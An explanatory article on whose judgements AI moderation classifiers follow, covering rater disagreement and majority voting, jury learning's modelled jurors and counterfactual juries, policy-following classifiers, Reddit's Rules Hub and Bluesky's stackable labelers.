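# Letting users choose whose judgements an AI classifier follows

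## How a classifier comes to follow some people's judgements

A moderation classifier is a program that classifies a post or comment as toxic or not, hateful or not, or misleading or not. News sites, social networks and AI companies use these programs because people write far more than human moderators could read. Most contain no definition of toxicity. They learn from examples that people have labelled and apply the pattern in those labels to new text. People disagree about what is toxic, so classifiers trained on different groups' labels will give different verdicts. Researchers and platforms have proposed several ways to choose the group deliberately, and to leave that choice to site operators, users, communities or a lottery.

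The best-known classifier of this kind is Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026. Everyone who relied on it has to find a replacement, which will be based on a different set of raters.

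### From labels to a verdict

The builder collects examples and pays raters (many papers call them annotators) to label them, usually with several raters per example. Next the builder merges each example's labels into one, most often by majority vote. Some builders instead keep the proportion of raters who chose a label. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the training score was the fraction of raters who had marked a comment as toxic. The builder then trains the model to match the merged labels. The finished model returns a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic.

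The threshold matters a good deal by itself. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, set it at 0.75 when they tested Perspective against their own raters. Perspective gave the comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, which makes it toxic at that setting, although every rater had found it harmless. When they looked for the threshold that best suited each rater, the median was 0.61, and for about a fifth of raters it was zero, which means hiding everything. Personal thresholds raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68. (The starting point was a low bar: a coin toss gets 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.)

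But a threshold only makes the classifier stricter or more lenient, without changing which comments score worse than others. That ordering comes from the merged labels, and merging discards some raters' judgements. If two raters call a post offensive and a third calls it hateful, the post is labelled "offensive" in the training data and the third rater has no further influence. This does harm mainly because some people are outvoted more often than others. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that majority voting, the standard practice, silences minority views on subjective questions such as toxicity. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled the safety rules of separate demographic groups and compared them with rules learned from majority-vote labels. The groups whose rules matched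 more closely included women, white raters and raters with a college degree, each the majority in its category.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each marked by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A model trained on the majority labels matched them on about 80% of the unanimous test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. On the disputed posts, only about three in ten of its predictions agreed with an outvoted rater. The raters had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 73% of the pairs of raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive", those words overlapped substantially. It therefore looks as though people read the same words and drew the line in different places, though three raters per post are too few to rule out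 careless mistakes.

Keeping the minority labels in the training data did not fix this. Muhumuza's team trained a second model on the proportions and found no significant improvement. A third model had a separate output for each of 106 raters, but averaged those outputs to reach a verdict, which merged the raters again. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points to a more general reason. A model trained to minimise its total error does best by predicting the opinion of the largest group, even if no one has merged the labels beforehand.

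### Ten raters, one comment

Suppose seven raters from group A and three from group B label the same comment. One rater from group A and all three from group B call it toxic. That makes four votes out of ten, so the majority verdict is "not toxic".

Now let the operator give group B a share *w* of the total vote and group A the rest, with each group's share split evenly among its members. The comment's score is

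score = (1 − *w*) × 1/7 + *w* × 3/3

When *w* is 0.3, which is group B's share of the raters, the score is 0.40. When the two groups have equal weight, the score is 0.57 and the comment is classified as toxic. The verdict changes once *w* passes 5/12, or about 42%, even though no rater has changed their mind and the prediction is as accurate as before. Setting *w* to 0.3 isn't neutral either, because that figure only reflects who happened to sign up for the work.

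The result also depends on how much the raters in group B agree with each other. If one of the three had called the comment harmless, equal shares would give a score of 0.40 again, and B would need more than 68% of the vote to change the verdict. Real groups are often split like this. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters to label posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was between 0.06 and 0.21. The study was small, with 21 completed sets of labels from people recruited through AI affinity groups, but it shows that asking the affected community does not by itself produce a verdict.

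### The toxicity dataset

Much of the evidence on choosing judges rests on one dataset, which Kumar and colleagues built for the 2021 paper. It holds 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five raters scored each comment from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). They came from a pool of 17,280 people in the United States recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters gave their own opinions rather than applying a platform's rules. The dataset is especially useful because they also answered questions about themselves, so later researchers can see which kinds of people gave which ratings.

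All five raters gave the same score to only 15% of the comments. Some of the disagreement was related to raters' identities and experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. People who had seen others attacked were less likely to call a comment toxic (0.78 times the odds), possibly because they had grown used to such attacks.

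Turning ratings on a five-point scale into yes-or-no labels requires a cutoff. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon and colleagues counted any rating of 1 or more as toxic, and with that cutoff the raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. Kumar's team set the cutoff at 2, "moderately toxic". A comment that all five raters scored 1 would therefore be labelled toxic in the first paper but not in the second.

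The 35.9% rate should not be expected in an ordinary feed, because Kumar's team took half of the dataset from comments with Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Their pilot had found that people disagreed most about comments with middling to high scores. Raters also saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which makes sarcasm hard to spot. Both features also apply to work that reuses the ratings, including the simulations in *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026), which looks at which groups a moderation system protects.

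### Accuracy when every rater counts

An older, often-quoted result is that a toxicity classifier's ROC AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when the labels of non-majority raters count. ROC AUC is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots the share of toxic comments the classifier catches against the share of harmless comments it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes ROC analysis as this trade-off between true and false positives. The area equals the chance that a randomly picked toxic comment scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

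The result comes from *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which used a different dataset, Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments with four to ten raters each. The researchers wanted to test classifiers against individual raters instead of the majority, without penalising a classifier for failing to predict a rater's slips. They estimated how often raters slip from 100,696 repeat labels, where a rater had labelled the same comment again. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, two of their answers will differ with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the observed *r* gives *p*. In one band of closely contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which puts *p* at about 0.18. The researchers subtracted this noise, drew ten labels per comment from what was left, and then scored an imaginary "oracle" that always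 gives the majority's answer.

The oracle scored 0.73, but the 0.95 was the best published real model's score against majority labels, so the popular version of the finding compares two different things. In a like-for-like comparison, one real model's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. The size of the drop depends on how noise is estimated, since a second method put the oracle at 0.81. Gordon's team treat the oracle's score as a ceiling for any classifier, which is slightly too strong for ROC AUC, because the oracle can only output yes or no, and one that output the share of raters who object would rank comments better. Still, a site that must either keep or delete a comment will disappoint many of its raters however good the model is. The same test barely lowered scores on a task in which people pick the intended meaning of a word, where a majority oracle still matched 99.7% of individual labels.

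### Where the choice can enter

A builder can choose judges when collecting the labels. For example, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* gave the same comments to specialised pools of raters and to a control pool, then compared their answers. But new labels are expensive, and the builder can't change the judges at this stage without paying for more. The labels may also reflect the judges' own views less than they seem to. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards labels that a model proposes and people only check, and checkers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion.

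Another option is to leave the labels unchanged and choose the judges when the verdict is computed, as in the ten-rater example. Jury learning does this, using software to predict the raters' judgements. The same data can then be used for many different sets of judges, provided it records who the raters were.

A third option is to supply a written rule along with the content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes an operator's policy and a post together and reasons about whether the post breaks the policy. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining. With this model, the operator can edit the policy's text instead. The approach still draws on people's judgements, because OpenAI trained the internal tool behind the model by rewarding it for matching those of human experts. OpenAI also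 reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better than this model.

It also matters whether the verdict is used for a private filter, which changes only what the person who chose it sees, or for shared removal, which takes the item away from everyone. Kumar's team asked raters about the two separately, and in 70% of the cases where a rater did not want to see a comment, the same rater thought it should not be allowed online at all. In the remaining cases, raters did not want to see the comment themselves but were content for others to see it. Private filters can accommodate that, and they let two users with opposite standards both get what they want, which shared removal cannot do.

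### Pluralistic alignment

Letting users choose whose judgements a classifier follows is part of a wider research programme called pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of one averaged view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, and later papers such as *Whose Alignment?* (2026) still use the terms.

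An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and the form suits long answers better than verdicts, because a comment cannot be both deleted and kept. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a given perspective on request. Someone must decide which perspectives to offer, and a broadly defined one ("women", "conservatives") can turn into a stereotype. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 40% of people find a comment toxic, the model labels it toxic on 40% of its runs. This is useful for simulating a survey but poorly suited to moderating a forum, because whether a comment was removed would depend partly on chance.

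The proposals for choosing a classifier's judges borrow from all three forms. An operator who composes a jury from modelled raters is steering, and can say openly whose views the verdict represents. Users and communities who pick their own moderation service steer for themselves, so people with different standards need not settle on one. Drawing judges by lot comes closer to the distributional form, since quotas make the panel resemble a population and no one hand-picks its members, although the panel still returns a single verdict. Where a ruling has to bind everyone, juries of ordinary users reflect some of the population's range of opinion, while panels of experts steer towards trained judgement. Weighting raters by agreement across opposed camps is the hardest to match to one of the three forms. Like the Overton form, it is meant to find what people on different sides would accept, but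 it rewards only the items on which they agree.

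## The operator composes a jury from modelled raters

In jury learning, the operator describes a jury, for example six women and six men with as many liberals as conservatives. Software then predicts how raters who fit that description would score a new comment. Gordon and colleagues tested the method on the toxicity ratings that Kumar's team had collected.

### The case for an explicit choice

A classifier that rules on disputed questions has to side with someone, and usually nobody deliberately chose the raters who make up its majority. The operator often takes over a dataset that someone else built, and can't tell from the merged labels that the site's own users would have answered differently. The labels also depend heavily on chance. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation*, Gordon estimated that "something like 40%"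 of the labels in a toxicity dataset would flip if researchers collected it again with other randomly chosen raters. Declining to choose the raters therefore doesn't make the classifier neutral. Gordon and colleagues conclude that operators have a responsibility to decide whose judgements their classifier reflects, and to make that decision visible.

Gordon's team considered several other remedies. A model can estimate that 60% of raters would call a comment toxic, but the operator still has to keep or remove the comment, and the figure doesn't show who the other 40% are. Paying for new labels works only if the operator knows beforehand whose labels to collect. Fairness methods mostly constrain outcomes, for instance by requiring a classifier to remove comments by Black and White users equally often, but they don't settle who decides whether a comment deserves removal. The team calls jury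 learning a form of procedural justice, defending how the decision is reached without promising that the result will be fair.

The original paper's example is Saanvi, an invented founder whose news-sharing site runs a standard classifier that she and her users often disagree with. She tries several juries and finds one whose verdicts make more sense to her. Then she brings in community members, who test alternatives and agree on a composition. The site uses the jury's verdicts to decide which comments its human moderators should read first, so the software removes nothing by itself. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) suggests a jury for a parents' forum: twelve people, half of them women and eight of them parents, with a mix of religions and education levels. Gordon (2023), in *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, extends the argument to poster design and medical treatment,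 where people also disagree about the right answer. The original paper's experiments cover only toxicity.

### Predicting one rater's score

No rater in the dataset has seen a newly posted comment, and most scored only about 20 comments each. The method therefore uses modelled jurors, each of which is a prediction of how one particular rater would score the new comment.

The approach comes from recommender systems, which use a person's past ratings and those of similar viewers to predict whether that person will like a film. Unlike most films, a new comment has no ratings yet, so the prediction has to start from the comment's text. The model therefore combines three kinds of embedding, which are lists of numbers that it adjusts during training until similar things have similar lists.

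- The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, and represents the content of the comment.
- The group embeddings represent the rater's recorded traits, such as gender, race, age and politics. Everyone who shares a trait contributes data to its embedding, which helps when each person supplied so little.
- The individual embedding belongs to one rater and captures how that person departs from the groups they belong to.

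A Deep and Cross Network, a design from large recommender systems, turns these into a score from 0 to 4. The "cross" part multiplies features together, so a rater's trait can affect the score for some comments and not others. Being religious, for example, might raise a rater's score for a comment that mocks a church but not for one about football. The "deep" part is an ordinary neural network that learns less regular combinations.

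Gordon's team first trained BERTweet on a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw. They then trained the whole system for two passes through the ratings, froze the language model and trained the rest for eight more passes. They froze the language model early because models of this type soon begin to memorise their training examples, while the new parts start from random numbers and need longer. Training minimises the squared difference between each rater's predicted and actual scores, without combining the raters' scores by majority vote.

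### From twelve scores to a verdict

The operator describes who should fill each seat. A description can name one trait or several ("Black LGBTQ+ woman"), and the operator can also pick individual raters. For each new comment, the software then goes through five steps:

1. It predicts the score that every rater in the dataset would give.
2. It fills each seat at random from the raters who fit the description.
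3. It averages the scores of the twelve jurors.
4. It repeats the draw and the averaging until it has 100 juries.
5. It takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

(Where the task is a plain yes or no, each jury takes a majority vote instead of an average.)

The median guards against a few bad predictions. If the model badly mispredicts one rater, the error will distort the averages of some juries, but the median across all hundred will barely move. The median gives much less protection when the model misjudges most of a group in the same direction.

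The software also reports how many of the 100 juries would have ruled the other way, which may be more useful than the verdict. The median will often be close to the average of each group's predictions, weighted by seats, so the repeated draws add little to the verdict, but they do show how much it depends on the individuals chosen. If 85 juries out of 100 call a comment toxic, the jury's composition largely determines the verdict, whereas if only 52 do, the verdict depends on which members of each group got seats. The operator can also open a single jury and see each juror's past ratings, the model's error rate for that person, and where the person stands within their group.

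### Conditional juries

The operator can make the jury's composition depend on the comment. The sample code in *Jury Learning* keeps six seats fixed and fills the other six with women if the comment contains "#metoo", or with Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In the Saanvi example, four seats change with the news category in which a comment appears. This resembles peer review, where an editor picks reviewers who know the paper's subject.

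This moves part of the decision to whatever sorts the comments. In the sample code, a tweet with both hashtags gets six women and no additional Black jurors, because the program stops at the first match. Gordon's team suggest grouping comments by topic instead of by keyword, but a topic model can also get a comment's topic wrong. Someone still has to decide which people each topic concerns, and those people may disagree with each other, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs.

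### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

A counterfactual jury is the jury closest in composition to the current one that gives the opposite verdict. It shows someone whose comment the current jury judged toxic how different the jury would have had to be to judge it non-toxic.

Let *p*ₖ be the number of seats that group *k* holds now, *q*ₖ the number it would hold on the new jury, and *s*ₖ the predicted score for that group. If the present jury has found the comment harmless, the software looks for the whole numbers *q*ₖ, none below zero, that

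minimise Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

subject to Σ *q*ₖ = 12 and (Σ *q*ₖ*s*ₖ) / 12 > 1.

The first condition keeps the jury at twelve, and the second pushes its average above 1 ("slightly toxic"), where the verdict changes.

Take a comment for which the model predicts a score of 0.6 from group A and 1.4 from group B.

| Seats for A | Seats for B | Average score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.87 | not toxic |
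| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | not toxic |
| 5 | 7 | 1.07 | toxic |

If the jury starts at eight and four, three seats have to change hands to change the verdict. An even split isn't enough, because its average is exactly 1 and the formula requires more than 1. But when Gordon and colleagues measured how often verdicts change, they counted an average of exactly 1 as toxic, and under that rule two seats would be enough. A site that publishes counterfactual juries would have to settle such details, because commenters would judge how close the decision was by the number of seats.

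The squares also affect what counts as a small change. Moving two seats from one group to another adds 2² + 2² = 8 to the total. Moving one seat within each of three separate pairs of groups adds only 6, although three seats have changed. Minimising the total therefore favours small adjustments across many groups over a larger shift between two. An operator who wanted the fewest replacements would have to minimise a different quantity. The paper describes the problem as solvable by convex optimisation, which strictly holds only if a group can have a fraction of a seat. This hardly matters in practice, because a computer can try all 18,564 ways to divide twelve seats among seven groups.

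### How accurate the predictions are

Gordon's team held back 5,000 comments with 24,545 ratings and compared the predicted scores with the real ones. They report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the two on the scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which gives each comment the same score for every rater, had an MAE of 0.90. A version of their model that was given each rater's groups but not their identity had an MAE of 0.81, and the full model had 0.61.

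Group membership alone thus accounts for less than a third of the improvement. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) take the result as a sign that demographic information adds little to toxicity prediction. The result doesn't quite establish that, because the comparison removed individual identities and kept the groups. Testing the claim would require removing the groups and keeping the identities. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning how strict each rater is, since the standard classifier in this test had no equivalent of the personal thresholds that Kumar's team tried.

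The full model's accuracy was also more even across groups. The standard classifier's MAE was 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters, about 35% higher. With jury learning, the figures were 0.62 and 0.65, a gap of about 5%. This is among the paper's strongest results, because giving Black jurors a say depends on predicting their opinions accurately. Later tests of rater modelling had more mixed results. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found that jury learning was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on this same toxicity dataset.

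To test predictions for whole juries, Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments, each rated by ten people, and treated each comment's raters as a jury. The MAE of the jury's predicted average was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Averages are easier to predict than individual scores because the errors partly cancel out. But the jurors were whoever had happened to rate the comment, so the test doesn't compare predictions for a deliberately composed jury with the ratings of a real jury of the same composition.

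An error of 0.27 is also large compared with the differences that decide close cases. In the example with groups A and B, replacing three jurors raised the average by only 0.20. Some of the model's error would affect both juries alike, so their relative order may be more reliable than either score. Whether a borderline comment really falls on the toxic side of 1 is much less certain.

### The juries that moderators chose

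To see what juries people would compose, Gordon's team surveyed 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord. Each moderator read a sample of comments from "YourPlatform", an invented social network, and filled twelve seats by choosing a gender, a race and a political affiliation for each juror. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and excluded two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", while the software would have looked for raters who described themselves as "Other".

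The team compared these juries with the dataset's "implicit jury", the average make-up of the people who had rated each comment. The implicit jury was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its proportion of non-White jurors, or about nine seats in twelve, and 31.5 times its proportion of non-binary jurors. The second ratio is so large mainly because the implicit jury had so few non-binary jurors. Their share was about 3% at most, since a 31.5-fold increase from a higher share would exceed 100%. The shares of liberals and conservatives were roughly the same in both.

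Thirteen moderators gave diversity, equal representation or fairness as a reason for their choices, and ten said they had favoured the groups that the sample comments targeted. One reduced the representation of groups that might harm minorities.

The researchers then ran the 16 juries on the test comments and compared the verdicts with the standard classifier's. On average, 13.6% of the decisions flipped, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points between moderators. The comments whose decisions flipped tended to be more divisive. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on those comments and 37.2% of the time on the rest.

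Some of the 13.6% comes from the new prediction method rather than from choosing different people. The comparison changed the method and the jury together, and the ten-rater test had already shown that the new method gives different and more accurate averages even with the dataset's own raters. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the dataset's implicit jury and once with the moderator's. The standard classifier's errors do bear on the choice of people, since its MAE was worse for the jurors the moderators had picked (1.05) than for raters in general (0.90). Jury learning's MAE for the picked jurors was 0.62.

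The survey's 16 juries are enough to show that these moderators did not want the default, because the shift away from White jurors was too big and too consistent to be an accident of sampling. But the survey is poor evidence of what operators would do in practice. All the participants were between 18 and 34, and the team found the Discord moderators on a server for discussing moderation, which probably attracts people who think about these questions more than most. None of the participants had to defend their jury to angry users or an employer. They also never saw their juries' verdicts, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the 13.6% that changed to the originals.

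The form may have encouraged diversity too. It offered seven options for race, and someone who spread the twelve seats evenly over them would choose about 86% non-White jurors without considering any particular group. The moderators used 5.7 of the seven options on average. A form that asked for percentages, or showed the make-up of the site's users, might have led to quite different juries.

### Operators who pick biased jurors

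The method lets an operator choose racist jurors or leave out the people whom a policy will hurt. Gordon and colleagues admit that selecting racist jurors will produce a racist model. They reply that an ordinary dataset may contain the same bias unnoticed, whereas people can object to a jury's composition once they know it. They compare such objections to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case argues that the other side has removed a juror on impermissible grounds. Their reply depends on operators disclosing their juries, which is a question of auditing.

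It also works better against a malicious operator than against a well-meaning one. Saanvi means no harm when she tries out juries and keeps the one whose verdicts make sense to her. But the jury is then hardly independent of her, because she has chosen twelve people who agree with her, and the classifier presents her own judgement as theirs.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) helps describe what has gone wrong. It separates three reasons a designer might have for following the judgements of the people whose feedback trains a language model. Raters may extend the designer's own views to cases the designer has no time to examine. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their decision counts because of who they are, even when the designer thinks it is wrong.

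Coyne classes jury learning under authority, but argues that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designer agrees to be bound by their judgements. An operator who adjusts the jury's seats until the verdicts look right meets neither condition. Coyne considers mixing authority and extension incoherent, because choosing raters for their agreement with the designer destroys the independence their authority depends on.

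An operator could escape this difficulty by fixing the composition before seeing any verdicts, or by handing the choice to the community, as Saanvi eventually does. Another option is to give up the claim to authority and treat the jurors as sources of evidence. People who live with a particular kind of abuse may recognise it when others don't, and on the evidence view an operator may pick them for that reason, however few they are in the population. *ModelCitizens* (2025) gives some support. A toxicity model trained on labels from members of the targeted group consistently outperformed models trained on outsiders' labels or on a majority vote of both. (Any such comparison needs somebody's labels as the answer key, so it can't by itself prove that the targeted group is right.)

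Choosing jurors for their knowledge and choosing them as representatives lead to different juries. If jurors are chosen for their knowledge, the operator needs a reason to think that each one adds some, and an equal number of liberals and conservatives is hard to defend on that ground. If they are chosen as representatives, giving the targeted group extra seats needs a separate argument. The operator can use jury learning for either purpose, but has to know which one they intend. The moderators in the survey used both justifications. Most wanted equal representation, and seven of the sixteen also gave groups more or less say according to their relevant experience.

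### Seats defined by demographic group

Labelling a jury seat "Black woman" suggests that Black women are interchangeable, and critics can fairly say that this treats a group as if it had one opinion. Gordon and colleagues call this danger the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group's average. To guard against it, they model individual raters, draw the jurors afresh 100 times and show each juror's position within the group.

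The accuracy results support that decision, since most of what the model learned about raters was specific to individuals. They also show a weakness in describing juries by group. If traits such as race and gender explain only a small part of how people rate comments, then specifying a jury by those traits leaves most of the differences between jurors to random selection.

In the example with groups A and B, five A's and seven B's gave an average of 1.07, a toxic verdict. If everyone in B would score the comment 1.4, all 100 juries will agree. Now suppose that half of B would score it 0.4 and the other half 2.4. The average for B is still 1.4, but a jury with the same composition will call the comment toxic only if at least four of its seven B's come from the stricter half, which happens half the time. Jury learning would reveal the split by reporting that about half the juries disagreed.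 A counterfactual jury computed from one score per group would miss it and report, as before, that changing three seats, to eight A's and four B's, would flip the verdict.

Narrower descriptions don't necessarily help, because fewer raters fit them. The test data contained 424 Hispanic raters but only 54 who were Hispanic, male and conservative. As the pool shrinks, the same few people fill the seat more often, and their quirks stand in for everyone who shares the description. The dataset had too few people to fill the seats for some combinations of traits, so the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the seat descriptions in the moderators' juries.

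An operator could instead choose jurors by what they value. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions for groups of people who share values. A user of such a system could indicate a perspective by explaining a judgement in free text, by picking values from a list or, where appropriate, by giving a demographic description. The operator could then give a seat to a juror who puts free expression first, whatever their race or gender. This suits a jury better, because an operator usually wants a particular way of judging and uses demography as a rough guide to it. However, it works only if the raters' values or reasons were recorded along with their scores, and it makes it easier for operators to pick jurors who will give the answer they want.

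### Use and successors since 2022

Four years after jury learning was published, no platform is publicly known to use it. Researchers have kept developing its central idea, which is to predict individual raters' judgements. Xu's team, for example, built a model with separate sub-networks that specialise in the views of different demographic groups. That work improves the predictions but does not address how an operator should compose a jury.

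The closest successor, Venire, uses modelled jurors to decide when to call real ones. Koshy and colleagues designed it for Reddit, where volunteer moderators usually decide cases alone and may not notice that a colleague would have decided differently. The software predicts how each moderator would vote. If it predicts disagreement, it recommends a panel, which decides the case by majority.

Koshy's team simulated this on Kumar's toxicity ratings. The best strategy was to call a panel when the first person's decision conflicted with the predicted majority. With this strategy, sending just over 30% of the comments to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them to three people. On a smaller and more realistic set, in which 34 crowdworkers applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness, reaching that consistency required sending about 60% to a panel. Calling a panel for the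 comments with the most predicted disagreement did little for consistency, because on an evenly split comment the next opinion is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. Moderators from other communities then tried Venire on real cases from the forum r/ChangeMyView and found its recommendations useful, but this was a study, not a deployment. A wrong prediction can change the verdict in jury learning, whereas in Venire it wastes a moderator's time or lets a disagreement go unnoticed, because people cast the deciding votes.

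Most of the tools now reaching operators let them choose a rule rather than a set of raters. *CoPE* (2025) presents an openly released classifier that, like gpt-oss-safeguard, follows the operator's written policy. It matched or beat much larger models across seven types of harmful content and runs on a single consumer graphics card. One of its developers, a co-founder of the moderation startup Zentropi, reports in Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* that the company's system took about an hour to produce a working classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people. This is a vendor's account, but a written policy has a clear practical advantage because it doesn't need a dataset that records raters' race, politics and religion.

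*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Reddit's Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators write the rules in plain language and don't select raters. They also decide whether the system flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. Reddit tested the system in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release for later in 2026. The site has more than 100,000 communities and 130 million daily visitors (TNW, 2026).

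A rule solves only part of the original problem. In an earlier audit that Koshy and colleagues cite, two people who reviewed the same Reddit comment as moderators disagreed 23% of the time, even though they had the community's rules to go by. A language model that applies a rule against "hostility" also has to determine what counts as hostile. According to Coyne, models that apply written principles interpret them by drawing on their vast training text, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture of the two. A moderator who uses such a system has chosen the wording of the rule, but has no equivalent of the jury composition to show whose reading of it the model follows.

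## Each user or community picks its own moderation service

Another proposal lets users decide whose judgements count by subscribing to one or more moderation services, whereas jury learning and written policies leave that decision to the operator. A community that likes none of the services can start its own. Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network with nearly 40 million users, has let outsiders run such services since 2024.

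### The case for letting users choose

Bluesky argues in its call for grant applications, *Labeling Services Microgrants*, that no single company can get online safety right for every country, culture and community. The disagreement Kumar's team found among raters supports this claim. It makes sense to offer several standards if any single one will be wrong for many people.

A second argument is that separate moderation services reduce a platform owner's power over users. On most platforms, one company stores, ranks and moderates the posts. When Bluesky opened its system to outsiders, it pointed out that if the owner of such a platform changes or comes under political pressure, users can only accept the new rules or leave. If moderation is a separate service, users can drop the moderator and keep their account, followers and conversations. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bluesky engineer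 Bryan Newbold describes the aim as giving people who dislike a moderation decision better options than lobbying a large company or quitting the network.

Scholars call a third-party service that sits between a platform and its users "middleware". Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) group it with other competition-related responses to dominant platforms' role in public discourse. The argument from competition requires only that users can leave the outside services they distrust. These services don't have to be more accurate than the platform's own.

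User choice also avoids the problem Coyne's analysis raises for operators who adjust a jury until they like its verdicts. Users can pick a service because they agree with it without misleading anyone, since its verdicts change only what they themselves see.

### How Bluesky turns labels into a filter

On Bluesky the moderation services are called labelers. A labeler attaches short tags, such as "rude" or "spam", to posts and accounts. It doesn't delete anything. A post passes through four steps:

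1. The server that hosts the author's account stores the post. A relay collects posts from all such servers into one public stream.
2. Labelers read the stream, or receive reports from users, and publish their labels.
3. A user's app requests posts and lists the labelers it wants to hear from. An index server, called an AppView, returns the posts with those labelers' labels attached.
4. The app looks up the user's setting for each label and acts on it.

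Of the three settings, "hide" keeps the post out of the user's feeds, "warn" covers it until the user clicks, and "ignore" leaves it visible, at most with a badge. The labeler's operator gives each label a name, a description and a default setting, and decides whether a warning covers the whole post or just its images. Labels needn't imply wrongdoing, and Bluesky's own examples include "satire" and "politics".

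The company built its own labeler into the Bluesky app, so it applies to everyone who uses that app. Users can also subscribe to other labelers. They can change the settings for many of the company's labels, but not for a few special ones that make the app hide a post or show a warning. According to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, labelers can't give this power to labels they invent, so subscribers can always turn those off.

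The app combines the labels very differently from a jury. Let ignore = 0, warn = 1 and hide = 2, and let *s*(ℓ) be a user's setting for label ℓ. What happens to a post is then

outcome = max *s*(ℓ), taken over all the labels on the post from that user's labelers.

Suppose Bluesky's labeler tags a joke about a politician as "rude" and a humour labeler tags it as "satire". A user who hides rude posts won't see the joke, even if they enjoy satire, because no setting means "show this anyway". In a jury of twelve, the other eleven can outweigh one juror's mistake. In a stack of labelers, a single mistaken label is enough to hide a post. If each of five labelers wrongly tags 2% of harmless posts, and their mistakes are independent, a user who hides everything they tag will lose 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%, of the harmless posts. (The loss is smaller if the labelers tend to make the same mistakes.)

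Adding labelers can therefore make a feed stricter but never more permissive. Someone who thinks Bluesky takes down too much can't fix that by subscribing to a more tolerant labeler, and has to move to another app with its own moderation.

### How many labelers there are and who follows them

In *Open or Blocked Skies?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) counted 307 active labelers in April 2025. By then the community's labelers had issued 34.5 million labels and Bluesky's own had issued 12.3 million. Community labelers averaged more than 100,000 labels each, far more than most volunteers could apply by hand, so software probably produced most of them. These totals don't measure influence, because Bluesky's labels affect everyone on its app, while a community label affects only the people who subscribed to its labeler.

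Outside researchers can't count a labeler's subscribers because Bluesky keeps subscriptions private. Likes on a labeler's account are a rough substitute. In November 2024 figures from Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes software projects, Blacksky's moderation service had 578 likes. A labeler from IFTAS, a non-profit that specialises in online safety, had 146, about the same as an unofficial labeler for fans of the game Warhammer (142). Playful labelers that hand out badges had the most likes. The network has grown since then, and people can subscribe without clicking "like", but the figures suggest that many people use labelers to decorate their profiles rather than to filter what they read.

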